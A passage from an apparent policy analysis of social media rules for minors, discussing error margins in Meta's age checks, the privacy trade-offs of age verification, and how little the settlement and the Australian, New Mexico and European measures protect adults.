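The checks will also make mistakes. If Meta uses commercially available methods, it is allowed to mistake up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and up to 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults, and those teenagers would escape the limits. Its own methods are allowed to do somewhat worse at first. These targets count only teenagers mistaken for adults, so a company can meet them by treating doubtful cases as teenagers. Some 19-year-olds will therefore be locked out at midnight until they prove their age.

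A platform cannot treat teenagers differently without checking users' ages, which means some loss of privacy. A design safe enough for everyone would need no age checks, which is an argument for changing the feed itself. That change would also cost the company far more, because it would apply to adults as well.

### Adults

Almost none of these measures protect adults. The American settlement and the New Mexico limit cover only people under 18, and Australia's limit covers only those under 16. The settlement gives adults in California no night block, interruptions or hidden like counts, though they may have to prove that they are adults.

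Politicians find it easier to restrict children than adults, and courts give governments more freedom to do so. Most adults would resent an app that the government required to shut at midnight. But some remedies, such as a feed that stops until the user asks for more or notification batching that the user can turn off, would take nothing away from anyone who wanted to keep using the app. Of the measures described here, only the European cases and a very high advertising tax seem likely to change what companies offer adults soon, and neither has yet done so.

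The settlement's age limit also fits the evidence badly. It will protect users in participating states only until they turn 18, but in the 2020 experiment, the Instagram users who gained most from leaving were women aged 18 to 24.
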